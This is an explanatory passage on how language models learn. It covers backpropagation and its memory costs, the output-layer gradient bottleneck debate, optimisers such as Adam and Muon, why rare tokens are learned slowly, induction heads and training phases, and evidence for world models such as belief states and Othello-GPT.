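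Programmers still use nudging to check their code, comparing a few slopes from trial runs with the results of their backward pass. Wesselink and colleagues point out that this can reveal a mistake but not where it is, so they checked their equations symbolically, one step at a time. Most developers never write these equations, since frameworks such as PyTorch derive the backward pass automatically from the forward one.

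Backpropagation's efficiency also depends on the loss being one number. Griewank stresses that there is no equally efficient way to get separate slopes for many outputs, because the computation grows with the number of outputs. Averaging the losses from millions of predictions into one number lets a single backward pass handle them all.

Backpropagation uses much more memory than running the model. In the hand-worked network, the slope for the second weight was the returning error times h, so the program had to keep h until the error came back. For a large model, the program has to keep the inputs to each layer for every token in the batch. It keeps the first layer's inputs longest, since the error reaches that layer last. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Recomputing the whole forward pass once adds 2 operations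 per parameter per token, for a total of about 8.

The logits alone can fill much of a processor's memory. With 32,768 positions and a vocabulary of 262,144, there are about 8.6 billion of them. In *From Projection to Prediction*, Dong and Chang (2025) measured 72.5 gigabytes of memory use for the standard method, which stores every logit before computing the loss. Their program computes the logits piece by piece and keeps only the actual token's logit, the largest logit so far and a running total for the softmax at each position. It computed the same loss with 2.3 gigabytes, in 54 milliseconds instead of 96.

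### Who invented backpropagation

Several people invented backpropagation independently, mostly for purposes unrelated to neural networks. Control theorists used a closely related technique, the adjoint method, in the 1950s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, wanted to know how small rounding errors add up in a long computer calculation. That requires the slope of the final result with respect to each intermediate value, which is what the backward pass computes. Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Linnainmaa described it in a master's thesis in Finnish, then in an English article in 1976. Griewank also credits Gerardi Ostrowski, who used the method to model chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa.

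Paul Werbos says he formulated the method separately between 1968 and 1974. His version applied to non-linear systems in general, with neural networks and economic models as special cases. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, he could not get it published until around 1982, after which many neural network researchers adopted it. The essay gives Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity" because his 1970 thesis was never published and his 1976 article had little to do with neural networks.

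*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous. It emphasised that hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs, came to represent important features of the task. Earlier methods such as the perceptron could not create such features. Training data includes correct outputs but no correct values for the hidden units, just as the example above did not specify a correct value for h. The backward pass still calculates a slope for h, which is enough to improve the weight that produces it.

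Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, wrote of "back-propagating" errors as early as 1962. But his units were either fully on or off, so a small change to a weight usually had no effect on the output, and the slope of the error with respect to that weight was usually zero.

### Does the output layer lose most of the gradient?

Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, apart from rounding, but Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the usual design of language models loses most of the error before it reaches the transformer's layers. The logit error has one number per vocabulary entry, and the output layer compresses it into a much shorter list with one number per entry of the hidden state.

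The hand-worked network has a small version of this problem. Its logit errors are −0.378 for "tea" and 0.378 for "coffee". The output layer multiplies h by 1 to get the "tea" logit and by 0 to get the "coffee" logit. The backward pass multiplies the two errors by the same weights, so the "coffee" error contributes nothing and the error at h is −0.378.

Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit error fails to reach the hidden state in models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They measured size by the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. The norm of the lost part was 95 to 99% of the norm of the full error.

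A loss of 95 to 99% still leaves between 14 and 31% of the error's length. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem and don't add up to 100%. In the small network, for example, each part has 71% of the full length. The range of 14 to 31% fits the similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the surviving error and the original.

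It is still a severe reduction, about the same as if the output layer compressed the error at random. A random compression from 250,624 numbers to 6,144 would keep around 16% of the error's length. *Gradient Bottleneck*, the Hugging Face page where the researchers released their models, describes the trained output layers as behaving like random projections. Better-chosen directions could preserve much more. In one model with a billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 directions were enough to express 70% of the logit error.

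To find out whether this slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. All had the same transformer with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but the output layer first compressed these into a shorter list, of 32 numbers in the narrowest model. In the most extreme comparison, the full-width model reached the narrowest model's final loss after 700 million tokens, so it learned about 16 times as fast. Narrowing the list to 32 numbers lowered a weighted average of benchmark scores by about eight points, while narrowing it to 2,048 lowered it by about half a point. The experiment gives no reason to think that an ordinary model would learn 16 times faster with a better output layer.

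According to the release page, the compressed gradient accounts for the whole gap, but a narrower output layer also restricts the forward pass. Godey and Artzi prove that two numbers per hidden state are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. But the loss depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that occur, including the less likely ones, and a narrow layer cannot match every distribution over a large vocabulary.

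Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the effect of restricting the backward pass from the effect of restricting predictions. Some models predicted with a full output layer and updated it normally, but the error going back to the transformer passed through a narrower channel. In a model with hidden states of 96 numbers, halving that channel raised the held-out loss by 0.059. Halving the output layer raised it by 0.180, so the backward pass accounted for about a third of the increase. In a smaller model with a more extreme restriction, from 32 directions to 4, the backward pass accounted for about two-thirds. These results show that restricting the backward pass harms learning. But the experiments removed directions that normally get through, so they don't establish that a model would benefit from receiving the directions that are normally blocked.

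Murugan also objects to calling the missing part lost, because it still trains the output layer. If the zero weight for "coffee" in the small network were a trainable parameter, its slope would be 0.378 × 0.5, or 0.189, even though none of that error reaches h. When Murugan removed that part from the output layer's updates, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than any of the narrower channels caused.

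The two papers also disagree about an experiment with an artificial language. Each text is one symbol repeated 64 times, so the only thing to learn is to repeat the previous symbol. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with about 106 million parameters on 41 million tokens of this language. It learned the rule with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate (step size) they tried and produced other symbols when generating text. They blame the gradient, since a transformer can represent the solution at any vocabulary size and each symbol appeared about 300 times.

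Those 300 appearances came in blocks of 64, so the model saw each symbol in only about five separate texts. Murugan tested whether this matters with a very simple network that had to learn an arbitrary partner for each symbol. The network got every answer right when each symbol's 128 appearances were spread across 128 texts, but only 27% right when they were in two texts. Seeing each symbol in too few texts is a plausible explanation for the original failure, but it is unproven, because an arbitrary partner has to be learned separately for every symbol, while a transformer might find a general rule for copying. Murugan also tested vocabulary size directly by adding thousands of outputs that were never the correct answer, and the loss barely changed.

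Murugan's largest model had 2.26 million parameters, almost a thousand times fewer than Godey and Artzi's, so the results may not carry over to large models. The most convincing evidence that the bottleneck is harmful would be a method that delivers the missing error and makes training faster. Godey and Artzi tried three changes to training, including an extra loss that penalised the mismatch and a method that sends errors back through fixed random weights, but all three slowed learning. Murugan tried several additional routes for the error, and none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate.

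## How do many small updates build up a trained model?

The gradient from a single prediction is a poor estimate of the average gradient over all text. In the drinks example, the average slope at the logit for "tea" is 0.1, so training should lower the logit slightly. But "tea" comes next half the time, and the slope is then −0.4, so half of all single predictions would raise the logit. Averaging the slope over 100 independent predictions reduces the typical error to 0.05, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.005.

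Developers therefore average the gradient over a random batch of passages before each update. This method, stochastic gradient descent, uses the batch to estimate the gradient over the whole collection of text. A batch four times as large takes four times as much computation but only halves the error in that estimate. *Muon Meets Mamba* (Battalov, Kramin and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 524,288 tokens for a model with 130 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4's batches reached 94.4 million tokens. Even at 94.4 million tokens per batch, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would take about 350,000 updates.

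### The learning rate

The simplest update rule is plain gradient descent, which the hand-worked network used:

w ← w − η g

Here w is a parameter, g is its slope averaged over the batch, and η is the learning rate, or step size. Developers vary the learning rate on a schedule. Most raise it from near zero over the first few hundred or few thousand updates, a stage called warmup, because the slopes of a randomly initialised network change quickly and a large early step can do lasting damage. They then lower it, either gradually or in a shorter stage at the end.

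Lowering the learning rate later in training reduces the effect of the noise in each batch. Suppose the loss is ½w², so the slope is w and the best value is 0, and every measured slope has a random error of about 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, w keeps wandering around 0 at a typical distance of 0.23. At 0.01, the distance is only 0.07, but w takes about ten times as many updates to get there. Starting with the higher rate and finishing with the lower one gives most of the speed of the higher rate and the precision of the lower one. For the same reason, the loss often falls noticeably when the learning rate is lowered.

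### Adam and weight decay

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for slopes of very different sizes. Adam, for years the standard optimiser for language models, adjusts the step for each parameter. It keeps two running averages, one of the slope and one of its square. With Battalov and colleagues' settings, the rule is:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and a correction, omitted here, makes up for both averages starting at zero. If one parameter's slope is always 1 and another's is always 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far. Under Adam, m and √v are both 1 for the first parameter and both 0.001 for the second, so the two move equally far. If a slope keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while √v does not, and the parameter hardly moves. Adam's steps therefore depend on how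 consistent a slope is much more than on how large it is. Adam uses more memory than plain gradient descent because the program must store two extra numbers for every parameter.

Most developers combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update by also subtracting η λ w. With λ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.003, the shrinkage is 0.03% per update, so a parameter that received no gradient would lose half its value in about 2,300 updates. Only parameters that keep helping to lower the loss stay large. (Weight decay also affects how well a model responds to later fine-tuning.)

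### Muon

Adam treats a matrix of weights as a collection of unrelated numbers. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, treats it as a whole. The gradient for a weight matrix, which adds up one outer product per token, can be rewritten as a smaller set of outer products whose directions are all at right angles, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value:

G = s₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Muon keeps the directions and replaces every strength with roughly 1:

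W ← W − η (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

In practice, G is a running average of recent gradients. Finding the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon first scales the matrix down and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 XXᵀXXᵀX

The formula changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and does not change the directions. After five applications, values of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.68 and 0.71, so a ninefold difference almost disappears. Muon stores only one extra number per parameter. It applies to the matrices inside the layers, while Adam usually still handles the embedding table and the output layer. Battalov and colleagues cite experiments on transformers in which Muon matched Adam's results with about 52% of the computation.

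### Why rare tokens need more than gradient descent

The choice of optimiser matters so much for language because most tokens are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up 9% of the text. Each token ranked after the 1,000th would appear less than once in 11,000 tokens, but together these rare tokens would make up a third of the text. Because this distribution is heavy-tailed, a model that learns only the common tokens will have a high loss, however well it predicts them.

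Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use a toy problem to show why gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly. Each token k has its own parameter w_k, whose best value is 0, and adds ½π_k w_k² to the loss, where π_k is the token's frequency. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k. If the most common token makes up 10% of the text, a learning rate of 10 corrects its parameter in one step, and a higher rate risks making training unstable. At a rate of 10, a token that appears once in 10,000 keeps 99.9% of its error after each step, so halving the error takes 693 steps. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each slope, moves both parameters at the same speed.

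The same thing happened when they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. To check that frequency was responsible, they added about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to a standard set of handwritten digits that had ten classes of about 5,000 images each. Gradient descent could learn the original set perfectly but made almost no progress on the new classes.

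Adam's advantage over gradient descent remained when Kunstner and colleagues used all the data for every update, so batch noise was not the cause. Giving rare tokens more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent. The researchers don't claim that token frequency is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they describe artificial datasets in which rare classes cause no trouble because no two examples resemble each other.

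If uneven frequencies are the problem, an optimiser that evens out the gradient more thoroughly should learn rare material better still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested this on facts. They first trained a model with 160 million parameters for 10,000 updates, using Muon for some of its matrices and Adam for the rest:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Held-out loss |
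|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value, attention output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All of these | 3.565 |

Earlier research found that the value, attention output and feed-forward matrices store most of a model's associations, such as the one between a landmark and its city. Using the Muon optimizer on these matrices alone gave 94% of the full improvement.

The researchers then trained a model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training text far more often than others. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all did well on the most common people. On the rarest, Adam beat gradient descent and Muon clearly beat Adam. This is probably because common facts contribute strong outer products to the gradient and rare facts weak ones, and Muon gives them nearly equal strength. For a one-layer model, the researchers prove that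 Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well, while Adam's balance depends on how the hidden states encode the facts. But the proof requires every fact to have its own direction at right angles to all the others. A hidden state with a few thousand numbers has only a few thousand such directions, and a large model stores far more facts than that, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. All these runs minimised the same loss on the same text, so the optimiser alone caused the differences in how well the model answered questions about the rarest people at a given point in training.

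### From frequent tokens to facts

Models pick up some patterns much earlier than others. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, which took 143,000 updates of about 2 million tokens each. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, built a tool that displays the predictions of these saved copies, including those that the output layer would make from the hidden states of earlier layers. For the version with 70 million parameters, the sequence went like this:

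| Update | Tokens read | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03 billion | Nearly uniform over the vocabulary |
| 64 | 0.13 billion | Comma, "the", colon, line break and "and" make up 67% of top predictions |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | "b" to complete a line of code that adds a and b |
| 2,000–3,000 | 4–6 billion | Idioms and grammatical agreement |
| 8,000 | 16 billion | "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is the city of" |
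| 32,000 | 64 billion | "Washington" in a similar test |

These are single examples from a very small model, and its knowledge was unstable. "Tokyo" was the top prediction in only 10 of the 38 saved copies. Its probability fell to 3% at update 32,000, when "Washington" first became the top prediction, and was 8% at the end. By update 8,000, the model had also learned that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but "oxygen" was no longer its top prediction at the end.

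The early part of the sequence has much broader support. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that predictions first approach the overall frequencies of single tokens, then move towards those of token pairs, and later depart from both. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* extended this to 1,418 saved models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The match between predictions and word frequencies peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. The pattern also held for Mamba and RWKV, which don't use a transformer's attention, so attention can't be the cause.

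Three simple measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities at the point when single-word frequency mattered most. The measures were a word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. After the first few dozen updates, or slightly more in the smallest models, they always explained at least half of the variation. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the frequencies of five-word sequences would justify. Larger models moved further from single-word frequencies than smaller ones did.

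### How a model learns to copy

Counts from the training data are of little use for predicting a name that the model has never seen. Suppose a story introduces "Mr Quill", and "Mr" appears again 300 tokens later. Based on word pairs alone, a common surname such as "Smith" would be more likely, but the story makes "Quill" a much better prediction. The pattern is A B … A, and the best prediction is B. Transformers learn to do this with an induction head, which is one of the parallel comparisons in an attention layer and works with another head in an earlier layer.

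The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token immediately before and adds information about that token to the hidden state, so the hidden state at "Quill" records that "Mr" came before it. At the second "Mr", the induction head computes a query that matches the keys of positions whose preceding token was "Mr", and "Quill" is at such a position. If that position scores 8 and the other 300 positions score 0, softmax gives it 91% of the attention. The value at that position carries the identity of "Quill" to the current position, where it raises the logit for "Quill".

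The process normally takes two layers because a key for "Quill" in the first layer contains no information about the token before it. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) showed this dependence by removing both previous-token heads from a model, which cut the score of one of its induction heads from 0.70 to 0.01.

Induction heads appear early and abruptly, and often leave a small bump in the loss curve. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, detect them by giving a model 50 random tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, an induction head attends from each token to the one that followed it in the first. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of ordinary text is no help. Earlier estimates of when these heads form ranged from 64 million to 3 billion training tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that much of the variation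 depends on the number of passages in a batch, B, and their length in tokens, C:

tokens until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For Pythia, with 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens in each batch, this gives about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. Okada and colleagues' model mostly predicted commas and "the" at an earlier stage than this, and could complete a line of code at a later one. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Doubling the batch size requires about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates.

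Induction heads form only if the training text repeats itself enough, because copying earlier tokens doesn't otherwise improve next-token prediction. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads when they selected text in which only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. They also found none when passages were 16 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for repetition.

Because ordinary text often repeats itself, a model gains little in the long run from having the induction circuit in advance. *What Survives the Reset* describes models that had a short extra stage of training before pretraining. After 10 million words of pretraining, their perplexity was 45% lower than that of models that started from random parameters. After 300 million words, it was only 1% lower. Most of the early advantage came from the induction heads and the components that supply them.

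Researchers disagree about how much else induction heads explain. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Early on, some researchers hypothesized that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most of this ability. Aoyama and colleagues cite later work that attributes learning from examples mainly to a different set of heads.

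### A shared order for later skills

The order is harder to establish for skills that come later. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when the model first got 80% of the answers right. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first. Capitalizing letters came next, then changing word forms, as in "run" to "running", and then translation. Tasks with several steps mostly came last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order.

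Some of the tasks combined two simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then to "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task was learned no earlier than either of its parts. It was learned before only one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

The correlations between models depend on the fixed standard of 80%. They dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They argue that this alternative is misleading, since a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. But a fixed standard puts any task that a model never masters at the end of its list, so the correlations partly reflect that the same tasks are hard for different models. The saved copies were also about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show anything about the period when induction heads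 form.

### Expansion and compression in the hidden states

The loss falls fairly smoothly during training, but the hidden states go through distinct phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked these phases in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), using Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They collected the final hidden state at the last token of thousands of passages and measured how many directions these states varied in.

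Their main measure, RankMe, starts from the share p of the total variation that lies along each direction:

RankMe = exp(−Σ p ln p)

RankMe uses the same formula as perplexity, applied to directions instead of tokens. If four directions have equal shares, RankMe is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. A second measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variation falls from the strongest direction to the weakest, so it rises when a few directions dominate.

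In the first phase, during warmup, the hidden states collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. In the second phase, RankMe grew two- to threefold. The models' probabilities increasingly matched the counts of short phrases in the training data, and the match peaked near the end of the phase. In the third phase, the variation concentrated in fewer directions again. Accuracy on a trivia test rose mainly in this last phase, after the match with phrase counts had levelled off. The larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression later in its run.

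The model's performance still depends on the weaker directions, although the names Li and colleagues give the second and third phases, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking, suggest that it discards them. Removing the ten strongest directions from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model left its accuracy on a science quiz almost unchanged, at 85% compared with 84%. Keeping only those ten cut its accuracy to 23%.

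Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a tiny linear model trained with cross-entropy loss. All three appeared only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The common tokens separated first, and the rare ones then had to share directions already in use. Removing either condition, or replacing cross-entropy with squared error, eliminated the compression phase. This makes the loss and the token frequencies plausible causes of the phases in real models. However, the tiny model used plain gradient descent, and the link between the phases and abilities such as answering trivia is only a correlation.

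### Why the loss favours this order

How strongly a pattern affects the parameters depends on how many tokens it helps to predict and how much it lowers the loss on each. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats. If the tokens follow Zipf's law, learning only their frequencies lowers the loss to about 7.6, an average reduction of more than 3 nats per token. A fact that comes up once in 10 million tokens and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time reduces the average by only 0.0000005 nats per token. With batches of 2 million tokens, most updates don't include that fact.

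Updates also build up more when different passages push the model in the same direction. At the start, the model gives "the" far too little probability in almost every context, so nearly every passage pushes the logit for "the" up. The pushes from word pairs conflict, because "the" is very likely after "of" but almost impossible after another "the". Until the model's hidden states distinguish these two contexts, it can't respond to both, and these parts of the gradient largely cancel.

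This explanation needs qualifying, because developers trained the models above with Adam, which compensates for small slopes. But Adam uses only one slope for each parameter, the total from all the patterns that use that parameter. If a common pattern and a rare one push the same weight in opposite directions, the common one determines the sign of the total, and rescaling doesn't change that sign. Muon can separate patterns that lie in different directions of a matrix, which may be why it does better on rare facts.

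Learning some patterns also depends on learning others. An induction head is useless without a previous-token head, and a previous-token head helps much less without an induction head to use it. Similarly, in the hand-worked network, the slope for each weight was proportional to the other weight. Suppose the strengths of the two heads both start at 0.01, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other. In the time it takes both to reach 0.1, their product, which determines the effect on predictions, rises only from 0.0001 to 0.01. In the next period of equal length, it rises from 0.01 to 1. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though training has been steadily strengthening its parts.

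Patterns learned early can also delay later ones. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers learning to continue random sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol. The models first assigned every symbol equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to the correct rule, which uses pairs of adjacent symbols. The experiments gave evidence that the simpler solution delayed the correct one. A partial solution lowers the loss, so training pushes less strongly toward a better one.

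Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for this pressure in two Pythia models. They chose 12 properties of text, such as a word's part of speech, and used simple classifiers to find the directions in the hidden states that encode each one. They then measured how concentrated the gradient was along those directions, compared with random directions and a control with arbitrary labels. This concentration first peaked before the classifier improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This fits the idea that the loss pushes on a property before the hidden states encode it clearly. But the result depends on using the first peak. When the researchers instead used the point at which half of the total concentration had built up, that point came before the classifier's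 fastest improvement for only 4 properties in each model.

Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the loss can act on the same property several times. In the smaller model, the classifier for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around update 300, and the gradient peaked around update 360. The model's own accuracy on a test of verb agreement rose fastest much later, around update 1,400.

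## Does predicting text require a model of the world?

Most text is about something other than language, such as a board game or a planet's orbit, and researchers disagree about whether predicting it well requires a model of its subject as well as its grammar. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 podcast that it does, because predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. "World model" has several meanings. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), recent work on the inner workings of language models has converged on a modest one, an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data.

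### Why an ideal predictor must track hidden states

Suppose each text records the tosses of one coin. Half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the text never mentions which kind it is about. Before the first toss, the right forecast for heads is 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the probability that the coin favours heads becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

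and the right forecast for the next toss is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same calculation works for any sequence of tosses:

| Tosses so far | Belief that the coin favours heads | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Heads, heads | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After two heads, a model that still gave heads a probability of 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.693 nats on the third toss, while the right forecast has an expected loss of 0.346. The loss therefore rewards a model for inferring the bias, even though no token states it. A predictor needs to track only how many more heads than tails there have been. The order of the tosses doesn't affect later forecasts, since heads followed by tails leads to the same belief as tails followed by heads.

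The general argument is that an ideal predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different probabilities for the text that follows. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that this includes histories with the same forecast for the next token. One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. For someone who starts reading at an unknown point, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "01" and after "10". But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time after "10". A predictor that treats the two histories alike will therefore make worse forecasts one step later.

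This is strictly true of a network that carries only a summary from one token to the next. A transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again, so it could rebuild the belief when needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious.

The argument also applies only to predictors with the lowest possible loss on the kind of text they learned from. Even these predictors only have to represent distinctions that affect the text. If some of the coins were copper and others silver, but the metal had no effect on the tosses, an ideal predictor would not need to represent the metal.

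### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues looked for such beliefs by training small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens along the way. One of these processes had three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For this process, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations, which had 64 numbers each, to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the mapped points. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and applied it to the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the map sent every point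 to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting did not create the pattern.

Shai and colleagues used another process to test whether the hidden states encode more than the next-token forecast. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs, many with the same next-token forecast. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between the next-token forecasts explained 31%. The researchers could read out all the beliefs only by combining the hidden states from every layer. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without the linear format, so prediction doesn't require it.

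These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports a more realistic test. While Google's Gemma 2 model wrote ordinary-looking English, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the resulting text. A linear map from the transformer's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

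Most of that score doesn't require knowing how the variable moves. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven still scored about 52% on the ring text. It could recognise each direction's effect on recent words, but it had not been trained on text that followed the ring. The difference between the two models disappeared on the tokens before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help, which supports the idea that the better model had learned the ring.

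The evidence from large models trained on natural text is much thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched such models for similar structures and found only one candidate that passed both a test of prediction and a test of whether changing it affected the output.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the position.

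Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree.

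They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra non-linear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, though the same probes got about 25% wrong on an untrained model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the possible objection that a non-linear probe might itself be computing the board.

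Editing the hidden states gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The model therefore uses this representation to choose moves, even on boards unlike any in the training games.

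A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe can recover the board if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, because the same rule works on every turn. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of each probe's score could come from simpler information. A classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored the flips identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. The linear black-and-white probe got 74%, so its score isn't evidence that the model represents the board. The mine-and-yours probe got 99%, compared with 81% for a classifier that ignored the flips.

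### How next-token training can separate true from false

Several teams have found that a single linear direction in a language model's hidden states separates true statements from false ones on many subjects. This is surprising because the loss doesn't directly reward truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the sufficient-state argument. If false statements tend to occur together, recognising one helps the model predict the next.

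Their artificial texts have four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In some texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has learned the correct attributes can use the first pair to predict whether the last token will be correct. When there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on that token by up to 0.69 nats if half of the texts are true, and by up to 0.056 nats if 99% are.

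Even at 99%, a one-layer transformer learned to use this clue, but only after it had memorised the facts. Within about 1,000 batches, it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1, even in false texts, where the actual token was usually different. A linear separation between true and false texts appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at around the same time the model became less confident about the last token of false texts.

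The separation arises because the attention layer roughly averages the contributions of the first subject and its attribute. If they match, they largely cancel out, and if they don't, they leave a longer hidden state. Normalisation then rescales all hidden states to the same length. Because a true pair leaves a shorter hidden state, the signal for the second fact is stronger after rescaling, and the prediction is more confident. Training produces this separation only if it lowers the loss. When every text was true, a model with all its parameters trainable never developed it.

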